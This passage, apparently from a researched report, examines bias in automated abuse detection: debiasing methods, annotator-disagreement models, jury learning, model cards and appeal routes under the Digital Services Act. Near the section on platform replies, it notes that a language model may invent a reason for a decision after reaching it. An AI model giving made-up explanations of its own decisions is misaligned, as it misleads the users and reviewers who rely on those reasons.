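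Gonen and Goldberg, also in 2019, similarly concluded that debiasing word embeddings can improve a measure of gender bias while much of the bias remains hidden in the relations between words. Developers should therefore test the decisions that people will receive, as well as the embeddings.

Bias in dialect is harder to find than bias in identity words, because it is spread over spellings and turns of phrase. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to stop a classifier relying on African American English. One part of their system, the encoder, turned a tweet into numbers. A classifier used those numbers to judge whether the tweet was abusive, while a second network, the adversary, used them to guess whether the tweet was in the dialect. After ordinary training, Xia and colleagues trained the adversary to guess as well as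 it could, then trained the encoder and classifier together to reduce

α × (error in judging abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

The second term is smallest when the adversary does no better than random guessing. They set α at 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

When Xia and colleagues trained on one set of 100,000 tweets, the false-positive rate for abuse on dialect tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On a separate sample of 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, which they assumed to be harmless, it fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Overall accuracy dropped by only about one point, from 81.2% to 80.3%, but more than one in six harmless dialect tweets in the first test were still wrongly flagged. They report these rates only for dialect tweets. If the rate for other tweets also fell, the gap between the two groups may have narrowed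 by less than these figures suggest.

With a second training set, of 25,000 tweets, the false-positive rate on dialect tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the dialect tweets in that set as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones to test on, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. Xia and colleagues suggest that such a small test is unrepresentative. That is fair, but the rate did not fall on the separate sample of 20,000 tweets either, going from 23.7% to 24.3%. If nearly every dialect tweet is labelled toxic, no setting of α will let the model both hide the dialect and detect what the annotators called toxic.

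Even on the better dataset, the method could not remove the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy dropped by at most ten points, and after a few more rounds of training the classifier's own accuracy collapsed.

### Labels, worst-off groups and thresholds

Given the 97% figure, a more basic repair is to correct the labels. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that annotators are less likely to call dialect tweets abusive if they are first told about the dialect. Xia and colleagues object that relabelling a dataset takes time and money. A cheaper option is to remove the examples that a model could get right from surface clues alone and train it on the rest. Zhou and colleagues compared such methods in 2021 and concluded that debiasing a model trained on biased labels works less well than relabelling the data.

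Relabelling only works if someone notices that a label is wrong. Developers know which tweets to check for dialect bias, but a second round of labelling by similar annotators would probably produce the same majority label for the man's message. Choosing different annotators might help more than any of the training methods.

Another approach changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training reduces the average penalty over all examples. Worst-group training reduces the average penalty of whichever group currently has the highest one:

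minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_G

where L_g is the average penalty for group g. Suppose 9,900 examples are of familiar kinds, with an average penalty of 0.20, and 100 are of an unusual kind, with an average of 1.60. The overall average is 0.214. A change to the model could halve the unusual group's penalty to 0.80 and raise everyone else's slightly, to 0.21. The overall average would then be 0.216, so ordinary training would reject the change, while worst-group training would accept it.

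This seems well suited to atypical victims, but it works only if somebody has marked the 100 examples as a group and labelled them correctly. The woman's forty-first message scored 0.22 and was labelled "not abusive", so by the usual formula its penalty is −log(1 − 0.22), or about 0.25. With the label "abusive", the penalty would be −log 0.22, or about 1.51. A method that searches for the largest penalty won't find the message, because the wrong label makes the model's mistake count as correct. With only 100 examples, the model might also memorise them without learning to recognise new ones.

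Developers can also leave the trained model alone and set a separate threshold for each group. If the model scores abuse of one group lower than abuse of another, a lower threshold for the first group equalises recall, though it also produces more wrong flags. This is quick and easy to reverse, but it requires identifying the group each time the software makes a decision. A platform could look for identity words in a comment, but inferring a writer's race from dialect or a recipient's sexuality from their contacts would be guesswork, and many people would object to the attempt. A platform also cannot set a threshold for men being harassed by former partners unless it has already identified them.

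### Telling a language model to be fair

These experiments used small models that are now outdated. With a large language model, a developer can simply ask for fairness in the prompt. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested such instructions, along with other debiasing methods, on comments from a dataset released by Jigsaw. It measured accuracy and how much error rates differed between groups by race, gender and religion.

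Debiasing reduced bias between religions in 96% of cases, but it reduced racial bias in only 50% and gender bias in 46%. The last two figures are about what we would expect if each attempt were as likely to increase bias as to reduce it.

Three language models given the same kind of fairness instruction reached accuracies of 66% to 70% on comments about race, 75% to 80% on gender and 74% to 80% on religion. The gap in wrong flags between religions was 4.7 points in one model, 7.0 in another and 28.6 in the third. A platform that copies a prompt from one model to another therefore has to test it again.

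A model without debiasing was more accurate in the same tests, at 78%, 88% and 86%. It had hardly any gap in wrong flags for race (0.5 points) or gender (0.03), but its gaps in misses were 10.0 points for race, 12.0 for gender and 30.9 for religion. Because this was a different model, the comparison can't show what the instructions achieved. But a detector can wrongly flag comments at nearly equal rates across groups and still miss attacks on some groups much more often than attacks on others. Much of the early research checked only for wrong flags, which would not have revealed this problem.

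*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) proposes giving language models personas so that they judge a post from the viewpoints of different social groups. Studies of personas as annotators suggest that any gains would be modest, because a person's traits predict little of how they would label a post.

When researchers swapped the genders in accounts of partner abuse, models answered differently. A maker could address this by having the software score each account as written, score a copy with the genders exchanged, and use the average. Suppose a model gives a woman's account 0.62 and the same account from a man 0.41, with a threshold of 0.5. The average is 0.515, so the software would tell both that it looks like abuse. Unlike the message about the light, the man's account to a chatbot would contain words that can be swapped, such as "she" and "ex-girlfriend". Averaging doubles the computation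 and discards gender even where it would make the score more accurate. The software would still miss abuse if the model scored both versions at 0.2.

### Why misses are harder to repair than wrong flags

To correct the overly high toxicity score for "I am a gay man", Dixon and colleagues needed harmless sentences containing a word they had already identified, and they could take thousands from Wikipedia. Correcting a detector that misses abuse requires abusive examples of the kind it misses. These are rare by definition and are often in private messages, and someone must first have recognised them as abuse.

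The tests also understate how much abuse detectors miss, because their toxic template sentences are blunt, such as "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". A detector can score perfectly on those and still miss most polite or indirect abuse. In the study of Perspective, the BNSP AUC, which falls when a detector is likely to miss abuse of a group, was between 0.94 and 1.00 on the templates for every word shown. Borkan and colleagues concluded that misorderings of this type were rare. Real comments gave lower and more varied results, but those too were public comments that annotators had agreed were toxic.

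Developers can write abusive examples themselves, as OpenAI did with its templates. They could have a language model write several thousand messages from former partners who watch, hint and keep coming back, covering every combination of sender and recipient, then ask people who have experienced such harassment to check them. This might work quite well for kinds of abuse that somebody can describe, but it can't cover kinds that nobody on the team has heard of, as with the defamed man on HeartMob.

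Debiasing also lowers accuracy, though usually only slightly. Park's repairs lowered AUC on real tweets by one to four points, and Xia's lowered accuracy by a point. Both teams measured these losses against the original labels. If some of those labels were wrong because of the same bias, part of the loss comes from the model no longer repeating annotators' mistakes.

### Who reports results by group

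None of these repairs can start until somebody measures the errors for each group. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 25 reported how much computing their models used. Studies from after 2022 were about twice as likely to report fairness as earlier ones. The review covers published research, where reporting bias carries little risk, and companies that sell detectors have more to lose by reporting it.

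Platforms and investigators match hashes to find known child sexual abuse images, and use classifiers to find new material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* listed questions that buyers of these classifiers could not answer, including how gender and skin tone affect the share of abuse a tool misses. Without that information, teams set thresholds badly and send the wrong images to human reviewers.

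OpenAI (2026) broke with this on 16 November, when it published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well, for its image classifier. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation, had helped it train and test the classifier on material from past cases. The card gives results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

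Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss 387 of those tagged Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups. A single overall recall figure could easily hide this difference.

The cause is unknown. Images of Black children may have been scarce in the training data, or may have differed in quality. The tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories don't measure how people look. They give OpenAI credit for disclosing the gap and want it to investigate and show improvement. They also note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because other makers publish no such cards. A company that worries about criticism has a reason not to publish such figures, since the first to report one like 61.3% will look worse than competitors that have published nothing.

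Lowering the threshold for images tagged Black would narrow the gap immediately, but it would also send more innocent photographs of Black children to investigators, with serious consequences for their families. More and better training examples would avoid this trade-off, but they take longer to collect, and OpenAI relies on outside organisations for this material.

Such a card still divides people into the familiar groups, such as race, sex and age. For a harassment detector, it would be a large improvement on what platforms publish now, but it could show equal recall for men and women while the detector missed nearly every case of stalking by a former partner. The detector's makers would also need to report recall by type of abuse and by the relationship between the abuser and the victim.

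## Can a detector represent people who disagree with the majority?

Debiasing usually doesn't change the training labels. If two annotators out of three thought the woman's forty-first message was harmless, a detector with equal error rates for men and women will still learn that it is harmless. Supporters of perspectivism instead keep every annotator's judgement and train a model to predict how each of them would label a new message. A platform can still take a majority vote of the predicted labels, but it can also see which annotators it predicts would disagree.

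### One output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe a design that later studies have reused. A single language model, BERT, converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, h. Each annotator j then has a small layer of weights, W_j, which converts those numbers into the probability that this person would call the text abusive:

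p_j = softmax(W_j h)

Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Most annotators see only part of a dataset, so for each text, training adds up the penalties only for the people who labelled it. BERT learns from all the labels, and each person's layer learns only from that person's labels.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues argue that majority labels are inconsistent training data. Two posts may contain the same insult, but if different annotators labeled them, one can be marked hateful and the other harmless, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

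They tested the design on seven yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech, using the posts and the 18 research assistants' labels from the work on stereotypes, and detecting six emotions in Reddit comments. The design matched or beat a model trained on majority labels. However, they measured how well it predicted the majority label, which it produced by taking a vote among its predictions for each annotator. In the man's case, the design would learn that one annotator objects to such messages and predict her objection to the forty-first, but the votes predicted for the other annotators would override it.

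The split in the predicted vote is still useful. An ordinary classifier scored the message at 0.22, which looks like a fairly safe "no". If 4 of 18 predicted annotators call it abusive, the share is also 0.22, but the split suggests to the platform that some people would object. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that this predicted disagreement matched real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence, and they suggest using it to choose items for manual review. But people disagree about abuse so often that a platform could probably review only the closest splits, and a message with a 4 to 14 split might not be among them.

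*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one model per group. This worked better than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately, and it took less computing. An annotator who disagrees with everybody would presumably be placed in a group that mostly disagrees with her.

### One message, two juries

Other researchers don't model individuals and predict only the spread of judgements, for example that 20% of people would call a message abusive. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that this shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why they disagree. The 20% could be people who have been stalked, or people who weren't paying attention. Gordon and colleagues want the operator to decide openly whose predicted judgements count.

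The model was trained on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators. They came from a pool of 17,280 people who also gave details such as their gender, race, age and politics. Annotators disagreed about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic at all. The model works like software that predicts which films a viewer will enjoy. It combines information about the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to.

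The operator then fills twelve jury seats by naming characteristics, such as six women and six men. The software randomly draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages, and anything above 1 counts as toxic.

Suppose the annotators had also said whether a former partner had ever harassed them, and the model predicted that those who said yes would rate the woman's message 2.1 on average and everyone else 0.6.

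| Seats for people harassed by a former partner | Other seats | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | (2 × 2.1 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 12 = 0.85 | not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | (6 × 2.1 + 6 × 0.6) ÷ 12 = 1.35 | toxic |

The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, while keeping the message and everyone's opinion of it the same. Three seats for people with this experience would give 0.975 and four would give 1.10, so moving two seats is enough.

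All this depends on the model predicting 2.1 for people with experience. Taking the median of many juries protects the verdict when the model is wrong about a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues note that it works less well when the model is wrong about most of them. If the model has learned from nearly everyone that a message without insults is harmless, it may predict 0.6 for people with experience too, and then no choice of jurors would help.

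Someone also has to identify which group is relevant to a message. Gordon and colleagues let the makeup of the jury depend on the text. Their sample code puts six women on the jury for a tweet containing "#metoo" and six Black jurors for one containing "#blm". The message about the light contains no such keyword, so a rule like this would not select a group for it.

The predictions differed from an individual's rating by 0.61 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version that used only people's groups, and not their past ratings, was off by 0.81, which fits the earlier evidence that traits predict little. The average error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65, while for white annotators it fell from 0.87 to 0.60.

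Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the answers. The people who had labelled the original data were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of jurors affects the verdicts, but nobody checked whether the new verdicts were better. The moderators could choose jurors only by gender, race and politics, which don't cover experiences such as harassment by a former girlfriend. Most gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

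### What the competitions found

Since 2021, researchers have run the Learning With Disagreements competitions, in which teams predict how people will disagree. The 2023 round covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The organisers' paper, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), concluded that the usefulness of modelling individual annotators needed further thought.

Two years later the question was still open. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third round, in which 15 teams took part. None of its four datasets was about abuse. The closest was a set of Twitter and Reddit replies in nine languages, which 506 annotators judged ironic or not.

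When teams had to predict each annotator's answer, a baseline that always chose the most common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and no other system did significantly better than this baseline. Teams did a little better at predicting how annotators' answers were split. The winner's estimate of the share of people who would see irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for giving the same estimate every time.

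The systems did much better on two small datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. In one, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the best system was wrong 12.4% of the time, against 34.5% for guessing. But the best systems also used the explanations as input, which a platform won't have for a new message.

The winning team gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Those examples produced large gains, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. However, one team with a smaller model found that nationality and ethnicity helped. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can predict a new annotator's labels.

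Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 works on modelling disagreement. They found that the most successful models treat annotators as individuals but share information between them, so that predictions for a person with few labels also draw on data from others. If a group has contributed little data, this sharing may cause a model meant to amplify the group's view to produce a stereotype of the group instead.

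### Who gets the worst predictions

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested this kind of borrowing in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). They ran 15 algorithms on each of 46 English datasets, 22 of them from collections about toxic, hateful, offensive or abusive language. The algorithms included simple averages, film-recommendation methods and five versions of the design with one output per annotator. The researchers hid about 5% of the ratings, trained each algorithm on the rest and had it predict the hidden ones.

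They then gave every annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of other raters who gave a different rating, averaged over the texts the annotator rated. For example, someone who rated three texts and differed from 4 of 5 other raters on the first, 1 of 4 on the second and 0 of 2 on the third would score (0.80 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.35. All differences count equally, so on a scale from 0 to 100, a 50 and a 51 count as much disagreement as a 50 and a 100.

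A regression estimated how an algorithm's error on a person depends on that score:

error = base level + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × hidden ratings + noise

Each combination of algorithm and dataset has its own base level, so the regression compares people within the same dataset. Sparsity is the share of texts the person didn't rate. The hidden-ratings term accounts for how many of the person's ratings were in the test. All three are in standard deviations. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating range, so it runs from 0 for perfect predictions to 1.

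| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (β_D) | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity (β_S) | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with others. When the labels and the algorithm's answers are both yes or no, the estimate of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred for each standard deviation increase in disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same estimate adds 250 to the mean squared error, so a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25. The effect is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it held up when Lowmanstone and colleagues resampled the groups of datasets and left out each family of algorithms in turn.

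There was no significant difference between people who gave many ratings and people who gave few. The confidence interval is narrow, so any real effect is probably small, which is good news for people who can label only a few items. But the comparison is observational, since nobody removed ratings to test the effect.

The method therefore works least well for the people it is meant to include, because an algorithm fills the gaps in one person's ratings with what it has learned from everyone else's, and that works best for people who resemble everyone else. The experiment may exaggerate this difference. Every hidden rating was of a text that somebody else had rated in the training data, so the algorithms could use those ratings, whereas a new message on a platform has none.

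Dissenters may still be better off than under a majority vote, which gives them the wrong answer every time they dissent. The regression doesn't test this, because it compares dissenters with other annotators. The large gain for Black annotators in Gordon's experiment suggests that some minorities benefit.

An average over all of a person's ratings also hides the cases that matter most here. An annotator might label 1,000 messages and disagree with the majority on only ten, all from former partners who watch the recipient and drop hints. Her disagreement score would be low. The algorithms could predict her other 990 labels almost perfectly, get all ten of these wrong, and still appear to represent her very well.

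### A minority view or a careless one?

A person who clicks at random also disagrees with others a lot, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. Lowmanstone and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the makers of the datasets to keep out invalid labels, so they can't distinguish people with a minority view from people who were careless.

Annotators who click at random could make an algorithm look much worse at predicting minority views than it is. Suppose that 10 of 100 annotators have high disagreement scores. Five of them click at random, so the algorithm gets half of their yes-or-no labels wrong. The other five hold a steady minority view, and the algorithm gets 20% of their labels wrong, the same as for the remaining 90 annotators. The average error for the ten is then 35%, against 20% for everybody else, even though the algorithm is as accurate for the five with a real minority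 view as it is for the 90.

Showing people some of the same messages twice would help identify those who click at random, since they will match their own earlier answers about half the time. Careful people are sometimes inconsistent too, and Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. With 20 repeated messages, a random clicker would match about 10 answers and an ordinary annotator about 15, which is too close to distinguish them reliably. With 100, the figures would be about 50 and 75, and mix-ups would be rare. Researchers could then rerun the regression on the consistent annotators alone.

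### Who chooses whose view counts?

A view can be consistent and still not be worth following. Annotators with racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, and a model that preserves every annotator's judgements will preserve theirs too. Supporters can answer that a judgement kept in the data doesn't have to be used. Under a majority vote these annotators already influence the labels unnoticed, whereas an operator who chooses a jury can leave them out. But the operator can do so only if somebody has asked annotators about their beliefs, and few datasets record even who the annotators were.

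Another objection is that a platform must still either leave a message up or take it down, however many views the model represents, so one side will lose. Gordon and colleagues accept this and argue that every classifier already makes the same choice. Majority voting also relies on a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data.

The jury method is a good answer, but it shifts power to whoever picks the jurors. Gordon and colleagues say their method represents progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A company that wants fewer removals could pick the people who flag least and still describe the jury as balanced by gender and race. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness tests in this field report gaps between groups without defining a fair result, so outsiders would have no agreed standard for objecting.

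Gordon and colleagues imagine a news-sharing site whose members try out different juries and agree on one. This seems workable for a community like that, but much less so for a platform with billions of users, where people would dispute the choice of jury as much as they now dispute the rules. Publishing the jury would still be an improvement, because at present nobody has to justify the mix of annotators a detector happens to learn from.

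The most promising feature for atypical victims, which Gordon and colleagues mention only briefly, is that an operator can pick individual jurors as well as groups. A platform could search its data for annotators who recognised confirmed cases of stalking by a former partner, and make them the jurors for messages between former couples. It would have to check that they don't also flag every bitter quarrel. It would also need some confirmed cases to start from, and the software would need data showing that the two people were once a couple.

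### Labelling together

Annotators can also discuss their labels before anyone counts votes. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, tried this with speech hostile to autistic people. Six annotators, four of them neurodivergent (having minds that work differently from the usual, as in autism), labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit over several rounds. After each round they discussed the sentences they disagreed on, and Rizvi changed the labels in response. At the end, the annotators designed their own labelling scheme.

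Agreement rose from −0.3, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level. The annotators had first asked for finer categories, such as "implicitly" and "explicitly" ableist (prejudiced against disabled people), but later preferred a single choice between anti-autistic and not anti-autistic. Comparing pairs of sentences took twice as long as using a scale and produced the lowest agreement. Each round used new sentences, so easier sentences could explain part of the rise.

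The discussions also changed the annotators' minds. One sentence described autistic children's responses as "atypical", and the annotators first labelled it implicitly ableist. After discussing the assumption that there is one normal kind of brain, they called it explicitly ableist and asked to be able to revise old labels. Rizvi also introduced a shared glossary that they could add to, which they welcomed.

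But working in a group can push people towards the safe answer. Annotators felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and chose "unrelated" instead. Their final scheme counted sentences that needed more context as not anti-autistic. The students who labelled posts about bullying adopted a similar rule, and both rules disadvantaged the possible victim when a case was unclear. Rizvi warns that simplifying the labels too far could let hateful content through or censor the community's own speech.

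Rizvi used the group's earlier findings to build AUTALIC, a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences, each shown with the sentences around it. Nine trained volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the dataset, and three people judged each sentence. Agreement was still only 0.25, and for the analysis Rizvi went back to the majority label, which classified 242 sentences as ableist.

The volunteers chose "ableist" 1,023 times, but the majority vote labelled only 242 sentences ableist. Even if all three people had agreed on every one of those sentences, that would account for only 726 of the choices. At least 297 choices must therefore have come from sentences that only one person labelled ableist, so the vote overruled a lone objector on more sentences than it labelled ableist. Some of the objectors were surely mistaken, but Rizvi plans to release every individual label, so other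 researchers can check which ones.

A small BERT model trained on AUTALIC had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the best of four language models that Rizvi prompted. Rizvi also reports that the trained model flagged many harmless sentences, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.90 unless the score also includes performance on harmless sentences, which make up 90% of the data. Nobody trained a second model on labels from people who had worked alone, so it is unclear whether the annotators' discussions and training made the detector better at finding abuse.

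Discussion can let annotators learn from one another, which neither a vote nor a jury of predictions can do. An annotator who has been stalked could explain to four colleagues why a remark about a light left on until two in the morning is frightening, and some of them might then notice similar remarks in later messages. Discussion takes far too long for a large training set, but it would be practical for the few hundred examples that a platform's policy staff label first, which set the standard for the rest.

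## What can be done for a person whose case was misjudged?

Better annotators and models would still miss some abuse. Suppose the man reports his former partner's forty-one messages and the platform replies "no violation found". His options then depend largely on the information in the reply and on whether anyone has to look at the case again.

### What people want from platforms

In *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, Hakami, Shafin and colleagues (2025) studied how people who have been abused online want platforms to respond. They surveyed 230 students at an American university that serves many minority students and interviewed 15 of them about a serious incident.

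Of the 230 people, 116 had experienced abuse. Suspending the abuser was the most popular remedy (78 people), ahead of removing the content (51) and labelling it as abusive (45). In the interviews, people also cared about how platforms treated them when they reported something. One man told Facebook that somebody was impersonating him, and felt the company didn't believe him even after he had supplied all the necessary information. Discord promised to look into another man's report, but he heard nothing more. A woman who had faced hate speech on Slack wanted platforms to detect abuse and confirm it, because "sometimes you don't know yourself whether you are abused or not".

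The survey suggests that men use the reporting button less than women. After receiving abusive messages, 48% of men had reported the abuser, compared with 74% of women. Three quarters of the respondents were men and all came from one university, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Hakami and colleagues propose a system that would give the woman on Slack what she wanted. The platform would keep deleted posts for about six months, so that an abuser couldn't erase the evidence, and would send the victim a signed, time-stamped receipt. The person reporting the abuse would pay a deposit, and other users would judge the report by vote or by a weighted score. If they upheld it, the person reporting would get the deposit back and the victim would get a certificate describing the abuse.

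Nobody has built this system, and its vote would have the same problem as majority labels. If one user in five would recognise the man's case as abuse, a majority of five voters would certify it about 6% of the time. The rest of the time he would lose his deposit, and he might take the lack of a certificate as proof that nothing had happened to him.

### A form and a reply that fit the case

A person can't report that there were forty-one messages on a form that offers only a fixed list of categories. A free-text box lets them do so, but some people find an empty box daunting. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (Falduti and Radu, 2025) cites an experiment in which volunteers tried to report intimate images published without consent, and felt something like the fear of a blank page when they had to describe the abuse.

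Falduti and Radu piloted a chatbot that helps people report abuse. It asks short questions about where and when the abuse happened, when the person discovered it and what they know. The person can answer in their own language. The chatbot then drafts a formal report for both the platform and the police, leaving blanks for personal details so the person never has to give them to the software.

Three experts tried the chatbot, two with legal careers and one police officer with 30 years' service. All three strongly agreed that it collected enough information to start legal proceedings. The other ratings are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent. In its table, one lawyer agrees that the chatbot's instructions were accurate and effective, but according to the text, the same lawyer rated their effectiveness as poor. No victims took part. In the sample conversation, the chatbot gave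 someone in Germany 112 as the police number, but 112 reaches the fire and ambulance services there, and the police number is 110.

The idea may suit the man better than it suits most victims, because none of the messages looks serious on its own. Software could put them in order and point out which ones mention something she could only have seen through his windows. But some models rate a woman's abuse of a man as less serious than a man's abuse of a woman, and such a model might understate the abuse when drafting his account, so he would need to check every line.

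The platform's reply matters as much as the form. "No violation found" can cover several quite different situations.

| Why the platform refused | What the reply could explain | What the man could do |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the messages | The rules don't cover this, and the platform hasn't judged whether it is abuse | Go to the police or a helpline |
| The reviewer saw only one message | Which messages the reviewer saw | Send the rest |
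| The rule requires evidence that the platform lacks | What evidence would be enough | Supply it |
| The reviewer read everything and disagreed | The rule and the reviewer's reason | Appeal |

Whether or not such wording protects people from self-doubt, it would at least stop the man from wasting an appeal on a rule that doesn't cover him. To use it, the platform has to know why it refused. A classifier's score of 0.22 contains no reason, and a language model may invent one after reaching its decision. A list of the messages the system read would be more reliable than either.

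### A second look inside the platform

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, gives people a right to complain to the platform. The platform must give reasons for its decision and mention the outside bodies that can review it. Under Article 20, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise these decisions, so a platform may not leave them entirely to software.

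In the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The error rate for all decisions is probably much lower, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong. The 30% figure is for decisions against users' own posts and accounts, so it is better evidence about wrong flags than about missed abuse. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. If those terms don't cover a case like the man's, an internal appeal will probably fail however carefully somebody reads it.

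York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, make eight recommendations on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation. They want companies to use software to help human moderators, not replace them, to disclose when they use it, and to audit it regularly for bias. They also want lawmakers not to require automated moderation. They are mainly concerned with content that is wrongly flagged, and cite leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time.

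The EFF also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to explain the context. This recommendation covers only people whose own content a platform has wrongly removed, but people whose reports a platform has rejected need to explain the context at least as much, since the man's case depends on it.

Human review can be a formality, though. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that requiring a person to review every complaint is counterproductive, and that human reviewers should work on improving the system as a whole. The man's case partly supports this. If one reviewer in five would see abuse in the message about his light, a second reviewer who sees only that message has the same one-in-five chance of seeing it. Showing the second reviewer the whole exchange would probably help the man far more. But he still needs a decision now, because later improvements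 to the system won't stop the messages he is getting.

Meta's move to language models for content moderation makes it more urgent to decide which cases a person should review. According to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board opened research on 1 October into how companies can use these models without violating human rights. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system and has asked the public for advice on when to send a case to a person, how to audit the models and how appeals should work.

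The Board hopes that the models will explain decisions better, prevent some wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warns of bias, invented output and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language. The research will lead to a report for the whole industry. Because the access is confidential, outsiders may have to trust the Board's account of how well Meta's system works.

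### Appeal to an outside body

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets independent organisations be certified to settle disputes between users and platforms. Nine such bodies exist in eight countries, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. They accept cases from people whose posts a platform restricted and from people whose reports it didn't act on, so the man could use one if he lived in the EU. The service must be free or cost only a nominal fee, according to Hughes's *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026). The decisions don't bind platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith.

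Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 63% when the platform had left content up despite a report. The table breaks down these left-up cases, using figures from the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

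| What the report was about | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 45 | 80% |
| Violence and crime | 183 | 75% |
| Hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Harassment and bullying | 79 | 37% |
| Misinformation | 310 | 31% |

Hate speech accounts for two thirds of the reviewed cases about content left up, and without it the overall rate drops from 63% to about 48%. Three organisations that campaign against hatred brought more than 1,000 of these cases and may well have picked strong ones, whereas someone who has been harassed usually has only their own case. The Centre also considers only whether the platform applied its own policies correctly, with reference to human rights, and each message in a series of mild ones could comply with those policies.

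The man's chances may be worse than 37%. If a platform doesn't supply the content, the Centre can sometimes follow a link to it, but a link presumably won't open a private conversation. He would then win by default, without anyone reading the messages. Decisions also took 65 days on average, and his former partner could send a lot of messages in that time.

Platforms often ignore appeals bodies' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the campaigners' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. User Rights, the Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, many of which it decided without seeing the content. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases about TikTok, but in under 7% of those about Meta's platforms.

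### Removal on the victim's word

The United States has gone further for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of. The victim, or somebody authorised to act for them, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent.

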